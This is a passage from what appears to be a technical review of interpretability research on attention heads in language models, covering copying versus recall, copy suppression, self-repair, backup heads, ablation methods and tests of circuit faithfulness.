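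Heads can also support the remembered answer by suppressing copying. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) identifies four heads in GPT-2 small that strongly promote the false answer (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10) and two that oppose it (L10H7 and L11H10). Removing the two opposing heads lowered the share of correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. These two heads attend mainly to the false word in the prompt, which suggests that they act against the copied answer rather than retrieve facts.

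Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced this work and tested the alternative. They did not remove the copying heads. Instead, they multiplied the attention that L10H7 and L11H10 give to the false word by a factor $\alpha$, where 0 removes that attention and 1 leaves it unchanged. The number of correct answers on 10,000 prompts was:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
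|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |

Strengthening random heads from the same layers had no comparable effect at moderate values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 100$, the model mostly gave neither answer, so the collapse reflects general disruption.

Campregher and colleagues then replaced the false statement with the true one. Strengthening the two heads reduced the share of correct answers to below 90% at $\alpha = 5$ and below 70% at $\alpha = 10$. Heads that suppressed only false answers should not have caused this drop, so the two heads appear to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

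Many of the apparently recalled answers may also have been copies. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the correct answer, as "Google Street View" contains the name of its owner, "Google". At $\alpha = 10$, the model answered 71% of these prompts correctly, but only 23% of the rest. Pythia-6.9B showed a much smaller gap, and its accuracy on prompts without the answer in the subject's name rose from about 30% to 40%. Suppressing copying can therefore help a model produce answers from its weights, but a recall test has to exclude prompts that contain the answer.

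### How stable the competition is

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of heads. When Campregher and colleagues varied the structure of the two sentences, intact GPT-2 gave between 10 and 2,186 correct answers out of 10,000. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found similar sensitivity in 31 models. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing only the question changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens of unrelated prose between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%.

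The effect of removing an individual head can also reverse when the prompt changes. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2B either a one-sentence false statement or a coherent passage supporting the same falsehood. For two of the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after the single sentence, removal lowered it after the passage. Removing L9H3, for example, raised the probability by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

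Li and colleagues also found that removing nearly any whole attention or MLP layer raised the remembered answer's probability after a coherent passage, but lowered it when the prompt contained no false statement. A rise in this probability is therefore poor evidence that the removed component copies from the passage, since general damage can also make the model rely less on the passage. The effects of separate removals are also not additive. The probability of the remembered answer was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.24 after removing the three most effective heads, and only 0.14 after removing ten.

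To measure the specificity of copying heads, researchers should therefore test recall with prompts that contain no conflicting statement. Conflict prompts instead test whether the heads influence the choice between two available answers.

### What a double dissociation requires

If removing a set of heads harms copying but spares recall, the result is a single dissociation. It does not rule out general damage, because copying could be the more fragile ability. A double dissociation adds a second set of heads whose removal harms recall but spares copying.

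Let $D_c(A)$ and $D_r(A)$ be the damage that removing set $A$ does to copying and recall. For sets $A$ and $B$, the minimum requirement is

$$D_c(A) > D_c(B) \quad\text{and}\quad D_r(B) > D_r(A)$$

Suppose the sets differed only in how much their removal damaged the model overall, and that more overall damage always meant more damage to both abilities. The first inequality would then mean that removing $A$ did more overall damage, and the second that removing $B$ did. These contradict each other, so general damage of this kind cannot produce the pattern. Each inequality compares damage to the same ability, so one test can use word overlap and the other accuracy. To claim that removing a set harms only one ability, researchers must also show that it damages the other no more than removing matched random heads does.

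Comparing damage across two scales is harder. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested whether ablations affect comprehension and production differently, but withdrew its index of the difference for each component because the index depended on how the two scores were scaled. The study also measured how much each ablation shifted the model's next-token probabilities overall. Matching copying and recall heads on a measure like this would make the two sets of heads easier to compare.

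*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that removing 87 retrieval heads from OLMo-2 lowered retrieval accuracy from 100% to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. The paper calls this a double dissociation, but it measures only one ability. The comparison with random heads is strong, but it doesn't test whether factual recall would survive the removal of the retrieval heads.

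No study described here supplies both halves for copying and recall:

| Study | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | Removing retrieval heads impairs retrieval from the prompt and largely spares recall | Heads whose removal impairs only recall |
| Venkatesh | Removing layer-0 attention in Qwen2.5 destroys recall | Evidence that copying and ordinary prediction survive |
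| Jin and colleagues | Removing two groups of heads shifts answers in opposite directions | Separate tests of copying and recall |
| Feucht and colleagues | Token and concept heads dissociate in Llama-2-7B | A test of recall |

Jin and colleagues come closest to having two suitable sets, but they measured both on the same conflict prompts, where a gain for one answer is usually a loss for the other. Feucht and colleagues used separate tasks, which is the right design, although the separation was less clean outside the Llama models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense tokens.

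Suitable candidates for the second set may already exist. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) identified function-vector heads separately on tasks that use information in the prompt and tasks that use stored knowledge. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the top 2% of heads on the two lists did not overlap. The top 20% overlapped by 22% and 19% respectively, about as much as two random lists of that length would. The lists are therefore different enough for a test that removes the heads on each list in turn and measures both abilities.

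Wang did not test factual recall when removing the copying community from GPT-2 small, so even the first half is missing for that model. Campregher and colleagues' data would be a good starting point, since they include 3,771 prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly without the false statement and whose subject does not contain the answer. The test must use facts the model can recall, because otherwise there is no recall for an ablation to damage. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-2 could not name who wrote any of the books they tested.

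## When other heads take over the removed function

Removing the previous-token head L4H11 from GPT-2 small destroys only 1.9% of the model's induction gain. When Wang instead removed the 24 other community heads that are not induction heads, the model lost 13.5% of the gain, and removing L4H11 as well raised the loss to 72.9%. Removing L4H11 therefore does about 30 times as much damage once those heads are gone, so testing heads one at a time can understate how much copying depends on it. An ablation that does no damage shows only that the rest of the model can perform the task without the head, which may still contribute in the intact model.

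### Direct and total effects

A head can raise the answer's logit directly, through what it writes, or indirectly, by changing what later components write. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these contributions. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when later components respond to the removal.

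Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues expected an ablation's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because the ablation should also disrupt later components. In most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that the total effect was smaller. When they removed an attention layer near the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda also found this self-repair after removing single heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The repair was usually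 incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

A total effect of zero can have two opposite meanings, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Suppose a component adds 2 to a logit:

| Later component | Intact model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Eraser | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Ablation gives the same result whether a backup takes over from a component that was the source of the answer or an eraser was keeping the component's output from reaching the prediction. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare what the later components write in the intact and ablated runs.

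### Backups, erasers and normalization

Wang and colleagues reported the first backup heads in 2022, in the circuit for indirect object identification. When the three name movers are removed, eight other heads copy the correct name, though they normally contribute little. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this response in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the name movers lowered the logit gap between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their normal output, the gap fell by a further 0.57.

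The freezing test shows that the backups cause part of the repair. Freezing them removed only about half of the 1.11 they had added, perhaps because other components compensate when the backups cannot. Rushing and Nanda point out that on more varied text, the backups sometimes move names even in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads develop because dropout trains a model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it could still encourage it in GPT-2.

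Neurons that erase part of a head's output can also reduce the damage from removing that head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. When they removed head L30H8 from Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

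In many models, layers partly erase the output of earlier layers during normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated directions. In these models, a head's direct effect may overstate its lasting contribution. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the results there.

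Some self-repair requires no response from any head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

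For example, if the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation tends to change the stream's length most, so it can hide damage as well as exaggerate it.

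### What the removals in GPT-2 add up to

If heads contributed independently, the damage from removing them separately would add up to the damage from removing them together. In Wang's results for GPT-2 small, the sum of the separate damages is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the joint damage. All figures are the share of the induction gain that the removal destroyed.

| Sets | Sum of separate removals | Joint removal | Difference |
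|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11; other 24 heads | 1.9 + 13.5 = 15.4% | 72.9% | +57.5 |
| Five induction heads; other 25 | 60.8 + 72.9 = 133.7% | 94.7% | −39.0 |
| Five induction heads; L4H11; other 24 | 60.8 + 1.9 + 13.5 = 76.2% | 94.7% | +18.5 |

The last difference is the sum of the two above it, so the modest excess of 18.5 points hides large amounts of both redundancy and overlap.

A toy model with two routes shows how both can occur. Head A does 60% of the copying and head B does the other 40%. Both heads depend on information about which token came before each position, and either of two earlier heads, P and Q, can supply it.

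| Removed | Copying lost |
|---|---|
| A | 60% |
| P | 0% |
| Q | 0% |
| P and Q | 100% |
| A, P and Q | 100% |

The damage from removing A, P and Q separately adds up to 60%, less than the 100% from removing them together, because P and Q can replace each other. But the damage from removing A and then, separately, the pair P and Q adds up to 160%, because A cannot copy without the pair, so its 60% is counted twice. In the terms introduced earlier, P and Q form an OR gate, and A forms an AND gate with the pair.

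Wang's redundancy explanation fits L4H11 and the other 24 heads, but the overlap between the five induction heads and those 25 is better evidence that the two groups depend on each other than that they are redundant. The balance differs between models. In GPT-2-medium, removing the five induction heads destroys 4.7%, removing the rest of the community destroys 75.4%, and removing both destroys 93.4%, which is more than the sum of the separate effects.

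Removing two heads together can also increase the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects without any redundancy, because loss is not proportional to the logit. Suppose two heads each add 8 to the correct token's logit and 50,000 other tokens have a logit of 0. The loss is about 0.01 nats with both heads, 2.88 with one and 10.82 with neither. Removing the heads separately adds 5.74 nats in total, while removing both adds 10.81, even though each head's output is the same whether or not the other is present. Measuring the logit as well as the loss would help rule this out.

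### Removing heads together

The obvious remedy is to remove heads jointly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, narrows the search by starting from a primary set $S$ that researchers have already identified:

1. Remove each remaining head $u$ from the intact model and record the change in the logits, $\delta z_u$.
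2. Remove $S$, then remove each head $u$ as well and record the further change, $\delta z_{u|S}$.
3. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same constant to all logits does not change it. When $S$ is the three name movers, scoring the other 141 heads takes 284 evaluations.

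Gong and colleagues prove that scoring heads one at a time in the intact model can fail completely. In their toy model, the primary set and a backup $b$ together contribute

$$[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

to the logits, where $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if not, $b$ is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if not, and $w$ is the contribution that the answer needs. While $q$ is 1, the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is also zero. It looks exactly like an irrelevant head. Once $q$ is 0, removing the backup eliminates all of $w$.

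On indirect object identification, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, choosing sets whose removal had a similar effect on the output. The figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads after removing the name movers lowered the logit gap by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

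Results on other behaviours are weaker. Across 12 tests, including some on copying, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to add induction heads to an incomplete circuit. The added heads worked better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next heads in the induction ranking in only five. The method also depends on the choice of $S$. L4H11's role in copying would show only if $S$ included enough of the heads that can replace it.

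Another check is to remove the whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports doing this in four models, using the same localization method on the remaining connections, and finding no second circuit with meaningful faithfulness in any of them. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit, but the method could still miss one spread over many connections.

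### Testing on corrupted inputs

Corrupted prompts let a researcher test one head while its substitute is unavailable. Suppose heads A and B both copy the word "river" from earlier in a prompt. Removing A does not change the prediction, because B still supplies the word. The researcher then changes the earlier word to "bridge", so that both heads copy "bridge", and restores A's output from the original prompt. If the model predicts "river" again, A must be able to supply it. A is also necessary in this patched run, because no other head carries "river".

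Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result in their study of logic gates. Noising can recover every part of an AND gate but not of an OR gate. Denoising, as in the example above, does the opposite. It cannot recover every part of an AND gate because restoring one half is not enough to bring the answer back. Researchers therefore need both tests. Even then, a successful restoration shows that A can carry the answer but does not measure how much A contributes when B is working.

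### Several circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that each task has one main circuit, with or without backups. They searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could perform indirect object identification with all other connections set to zero, and penalized later searches for reusing connections that earlier ones had found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

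This is less surprising because many sets of connections can pass such a test. If 20 connections each add 1 to the correct name's lead and a lead of 10 is enough, 184,756 different sets of ten will pass. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for models in which the connections' contributions approximately add up.

They argue that their circuits differ from backups because all of them are active in the intact model. The evidence for this is incomplete, because each circuit passed only after they had disabled the rest of the model, and disabling it could itself activate backups. The circuits are also not independent alternatives. Removing either of the two circuits lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly the rate from guessing between the names, although more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both, or the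 remaining connections may interfere.

A small set of shared connections could explain much of this. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits were over 90% accurate on their own, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. These three run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is one of the two copy-suppressing heads described earlier, so in the intact model it lowers the score of the correct name. With its queries and keys cut off from the input, it probably attends evenly to every position, so it suppresses the repeated name twice and the correct name once. The correct name would then score higher, but through a different mechanism from the one the intact model uses.

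Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But the result is hard to explain from the chain alone, because cutting any one link should break the chain.

Some of the variety may come from treating different tasks as one. When Chen and colleagues searched for circuits separately for each order of names in the sentence, they found accurate circuits without the three core connections, but they found none when they combined the orders. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on another.

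The criterion for success matters too, because a stricter one rules out some of the alternative circuits, though not all. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits only to produce the right name, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections. When they required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the two least similar shared 34%.

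A circuit that passes these tests is one set of components that can produce the behaviour, so calling it "the circuit" overstates the result. If ablating a set of heads destroys a behaviour, no circuit entirely outside that set can produce it, unless the remaining components interfere. Removing the 30 community heads from GPT-2 small destroys 94.7% of the induction gain, so any circuit that fully accounts for this copying probably includes at least one of them. The ablation does not show which one, or whether every such circuit includes the same one.

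## From heads that matter to the mechanism claimed

An ablation can show that a model needs a head without showing what the head does. Removing L0H0 from GPT-2 small makes copying worse. L0H0 might find the earlier occurrence of a word, carry the answer forward, or only supply a constant that later layers rely on. Huang arranges claims about heads on a ladder with five steps, from weakest to strongest:

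| Step | Claim about a head | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The head behaves in a characteristic way when the model copies | Attention weights or outputs recorded during copying |
| Decodability | The head's output contains the relevant information | A simple classifier that identifies the answer from this output on new prompts |
| Intervention effect | Copying changes when the head changes | An ablation on new prompts, compared with matched control heads |
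| Specific contribution | The head matters more for copying than for other abilities | The same ablation on other tasks that the intact model can do |
| Mechanistic role | The head performs a particular step of the computation | Changes to the head's input that alter its output as the explanation predicts |

Huang places the five heads selected in GPT-2 small on the third step because the evidence that they are specific to copying did not hold up in a larger run. To reach the fifth step, Huang suggests activation patching, studying how the heads respond to different inputs, or changing their outputs along chosen directions.

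*Reading Without a Reader* offers some evidence for the fourth step in Pythia-160M. Removing L4H6, the head with the highest induction score, harmed copying more than removing any of 24 random heads did. The model still distinguished real words from impossible letter strings as clearly as before. The impossible strings took 4.36 more bits per byte than the real words, compared with 4.32 more in the intact model. But this is an easy test of specificity, because the two abilities have so little in common.

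A head doesn't always pass these tests in order. When Liu zeroed L14H4 in Gemma-2-2B, almost all of the damage came from losing a constant, which contains no information about the prompt to decode. A head can also have a well-established role but fail the specificity test, as GPT-2's induction heads could if the comparison task were indirect object identification.

### Two lists of copying heads in GPT-2

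Huang's five heads are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. None is among the five that attend most like induction heads in Wang's study, which are all in layers 5 to 7. An induction head matches the current token with the one before the answer. L0H0, L0H7 and L0H10 cannot do this, because a head in layer 0 reads only tokens and their positions, so its keys contain nothing about the preceding token. L1H3 could do it only by using the output of a layer 0 head. L11H0 is in the last layer, so no later head can read its output, and it can affect the answer only through what it writes at the final position.

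The two studies also used different prompts. Huang's have eight tokens and four distinct words, while Wang's have two blocks of 128 random tokens. A model that predicts only that the next word will repeat one of Huang's four, giving each a probability of one quarter, would score a log-probability of −1.39 nats. GPT-2 averages −0.83, so identifying the right word adds only 0.56 nats. With Wang's 128 tokens, the same strategy yields −4.85 nats and GPT-2 averages −0.21, a gain of 4.64. Much of the 0.41-nat damage in Huang's test could therefore come from making the model less likely to repeat words at all. The answer is also always four positions back in Huang's prompts, so a head could find it by position alone.

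The ablations also differ, since Huang zeroed one head at a time and Wang mean-ablated the five induction heads together. In *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroing only the top induction head in GPT-2 small slightly improved copying, so the absence of the induction heads from Huang's list is weak evidence against them.

Huang saved the effect of every head, so researchers could check where the five induction heads rank. Removing Huang's early heads and checking whether the induction heads still attend to the right token would be more informative. If that attention weakened, the early heads would be contributing to it. If it stayed the same, they would have to matter in some other way.

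### What early heads may supply to any task

First-layer heads can matter for copying because they matter for nearly everything the model does. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories, some of which introduced a codeword that the model later had to produce. Removing all 16 first-layer heads raised the loss on the stories from 1.71 to 3.96 nats, so the layer supports ordinary prediction.

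Four of these heads had a narrower role. Removing L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15 lowered codeword recall from 84% to 15%, while removing four other first-layer heads left it at 85%. Both removals raised the loss on the stories to about 1.8 nats. This is good evidence of a specific contribution, which is the fourth step of the ladder.

The mechanism is less certain. When the model has to give the codeword, the four heads attend to its first occurrence 42 to 95 times as strongly as to an average position, and Xu likens them to induction heads. But induction depends on which token came before the codeword, and a first-layer head has no information about that. A simpler explanation is that the heads recognize the codewords themselves, which all came from a fixed list of 512 tokens. If the heads stopped attending to a codeword from outside the list, that would show they were recognizing particular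 words, not following the induction rule.

### Breaking one step of the mechanism

If induction heads depend on traces left by previous-token heads, removing the previous-token heads should stop the model from copying. Xu tested this prediction in three models with about 1 billion active parameters, using 2,000 prompts that each repeated a single pair of random tokens.

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy, intact | After removal | Control heads removed |
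|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The results agree with the prediction, but the intact models copied correctly on only 81, 20 and 96 of the 2,000 prompts. A modest disturbance could therefore bring those counts close to zero. In OLMoE, removing control heads eliminated almost three quarters of the correct answers.

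The control figures are also identical to those Xu gives for another experiment, which removed three or four induction heads. The previous-token heads are more numerous and mostly in earlier layers, so they apparently had no matched control of their own. A single control set would also be unreliable, since accuracy in a further test on Pythia 1B ranged from 0.65% to 36.05% depending on which of nine random sets was removed.

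In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads are on both the previous-token list and the induction list, so the ablation may have directly broken the second step of the mechanism. Pythia 1B has no such overlap, so it provides the clearest evidence of the three, but its previous-token heads could still support copying in some other way. A more direct test would alter the output of the previous-token heads only where the induction heads compute their keys, then check whether the induction heads stop attending to the right position.

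Xu's results for a model the size of GPT-2 small show why such a test should cover several heads. The intact model copied correctly 16.1% of the time. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered that rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. Several previous-token heads may be able to supply the same information, as appears to be true of L4H11 and other heads in GPT-2 small.

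### Changing what a head reads

Researchers can also leave the heads in place and change the information that reaches them. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with name copying in Pythia models early in training. At that stage, the models tend to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "John". After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M preferred the correct name in only 32% of cases. The test had three steps:

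1. They selected heads whose usual output made the wrong name more likely, and fixed this list before turning to new prompts.
2. On the new prompts, they replaced the first "John" with "Mary" and stored the value vectors that the selected heads computed at that position.
3. They ran the original prompt again with these stored vectors in place of the heads' own values there, leaving everything else that the heads read unchanged.

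After the swap, a head that copies the name it reads should support "Mary" instead of "John". The heads' combined output shifted this way in all four models. Dahiya and Blondin measured the logit of the correct name minus the higher logit of two other names, the repeated name and one not in the prompt. The swap raised this margin by 0.97 in Pythia-160M, 0.41 in a separately trained model of the same size, 0.60 in Pythia-410M and 0.21 in Pythia-1B.

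This is evidence about what the heads move as a group, which an ablation cannot provide. It doesn't test how they find the name, because the swap changed only their values. Testing an induction head on the sequence "A B … A" would take two swaps. Replacing B with C in the head's values should make it promote C, and replacing the information about the first A in its keys should make it stop attending to B.

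Another experiment by Dahiya and Blondin shows why swaps need controls. At the second "John", they replaced the whole residual stream in several layers with its state from a prompt that had a different name in that position. This moved the logit gap between the two names by 0.95 in favour of the correct one. A random vector of the same length moved it by 0.92, so nearly all of the effect came from destroying the original contents rather than from what replaced them.

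### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, introduced in 2022, tests a complete explanation at once. The researcher states which information each part of the mechanism depends on, then replaces all other information with values from unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

An early test used a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Running its two induction heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens chosen because induction often helps predict them. The researchers then gave the heads only the information they need under the standard account, and measured how much of the 0.053 increase this reversed.

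| Restriction on the induction heads | Difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the attended token | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The standard account therefore captured only about a third of what these heads contributed. It was least accurate for the queries, partly because they also drew on first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. Adding those first-layer heads to the explanation and letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens instead of one raised this to 86%.

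Huang's early heads might therefore play a role in GPT-2 by preparing the queries of induction heads, among other possible roles. The test also shows that an explanation can be roughly right about each part and still fail as a whole. Ablating the same heads separately would not reveal that failure.

### Patterns without function, and function without patterns

Many mechanistic claims start from an attention pattern, but Xu found that pattern and function can come apart during training. As described earlier, the heads in OLMo 1B that later attend to the first token mattered before they had this pattern, while the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B had their pattern before removing them did any harm. The mixture-of-experts model OLMoE provides a longer series for heads that attend to the first token:

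| Training tokens | Attention to the first token, relative to a random position | Loss of accuracy beyond controls, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| 104 billion | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| 209 billion | 19.7 | 4.9 |
| 419 billion | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| 838 billion | 187 | 5.8 |

The pattern became about 40 times as strong, but the heads did not become more important by this measure. From 104 billion tokens onwards, removing them changed the loss about as much as removing random heads did, so the evidence that they mattered comes mainly from accuracy.

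Xu interprets the early results as evidence that the heads' function is present before its pattern appears. But the heads may have had a different function at first. The ablation shows that removing them makes predictions worse, which doesn't establish that the same function is lost each time.

Timing may explain the opposite case in Pythia 1B. Xu tested the previous-token heads at training step 512, but Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in the Pythia models only at around step 1,000. The previous-token heads may already have been passing on information that no later head could yet use. Xu leaves the cause open, but when a mechanism needs two heads, the first can seem unimportant until the second has formed.

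A head's attention pattern and function can also develop together. In Pythia-160M, Dahiya and Blondin traced L8H9, a head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model. At step 2,000, the head gave the second mention of that name 0.9% of its attention and hardly affected the name's logit. A thousand steps later, it gave that mention 85% of its attention and contributed −1.34 to the name's logit. Copying the finished head's weights into the step-2,000 model raised accuracy from 32% to 69%, which is strong evidence that what this head learned contributes to the recovery in accuracy.

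### Training a model to have more induction heads

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction directly. With the same amount of computation, they trained some models on natural text only and others on a mixture that included sequences of 20 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. They then removed either the head with the highest induction score in each layer or an equal number of random heads, and measured the change in the average score on 19 few-shot tasks.

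| Parameters | Natural text: induction / random heads removed | Text with copying: induction / random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% / +17.0% | −4.9% / +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% / −4.2% | −10.3% / +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% / −4.0% | −14.5% / −2.6% |

Removing the induction heads always did the most damage in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that extra training on copying can make induction heads more visible without making the model depend on them more. They suggest that this training creates redundant heads.

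Accounting for the random removals makes the evidence less clear. In the 0.5-billion-parameter models, the gap between removing induction heads and removing random heads was 10.4 points with natural text and 14.1 with copying practice, which reverses the order. In the largest models, training on natural text alone produced the stronger induction scores, so the more visible heads were also the more important.

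The smallest models fit the conclusion best, but removing random heads from one of them improved its score by 17%, which indicates how noisy the comparison is. The ablation took one head from every layer, so it also removed many heads that do no induction. In the smallest model trained on natural text, only 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive copying score. Because the experiment measured few-shot learning, heads that the model needs only for literal copying would look unimportant.

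### Heads with several jobs

Even a correct account of what a head does on test prompts may cover only part of its function. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for examining attention heads on ordinary text. One early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to help the model keep track of line length by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so these behaviours are probably distinct functions.

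Removing this head should impair the model's handling of line breaks, years and long words, even if the account of each job is right. A researcher who tested only line breaks would miss the other two jobs, and one who required the damage to be limited to line breaks would wrongly reject the head. Early heads of this kind may be especially likely to affect a copying test for reasons other than copying.

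A head's apparently separate jobs can also turn out to be a single, more general one. Another head in the same model selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the text that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it more generally picks out content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, but they are not certain because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

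Narrow tests can also miss induction. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because it matches line endings by sound rather than by token. It then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. The usual induction score relies on repeated tokens, so it misses this behaviour.

### The MLP in the same layer

Attention heads may also be only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* compared removing the top induction head with removing the MLP in the same layer in eight small models. Removing the MLP damaged copying more in five of them, and removing the head damaged it more in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The paper therefore claims that induction heads contribute to copying, not that attention matters more than MLPs.

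The comparison favours the MLPs because an MLP is much larger than a single head, with 24 times as many weights in GPT-2 small. The study compared the heads with random heads but did not compare the MLPs with MLPs in other layers, so some of the damage from ablating the MLPs may not be specific to copying.

In the GPT-2 and OPT models, an MLP reads the residual stream after the heads in its layer have written to it, so it could process the copied token further before the model makes its prediction. In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input in parallel, so only MLPs in later layers could do this. Researchers could test for this by removing the head while holding the output of one of these MLPs at its normal value. If this impaired copying less than removing the head alone, part of the head's effect would pass through that MLP, and an account of the mechanism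 would have to include both.

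## Running the circuit alone and ranking localization methods

Most of the experiments so far ablated the candidate heads and left the rest of the model intact. Researchers can also do the reverse, ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the circuit performs the task alone. This test can show that a list of components is incomplete. If a behaviour needs ten heads and a method finds only one, ablating that head destroys the behaviour, but the head can't produce it alone.

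### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The usual measure is faithfulness. Let $m(S)$ be the average value of a readout, such as the logit gap between the right and the wrong answer, when only the components in $S$ work normally. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

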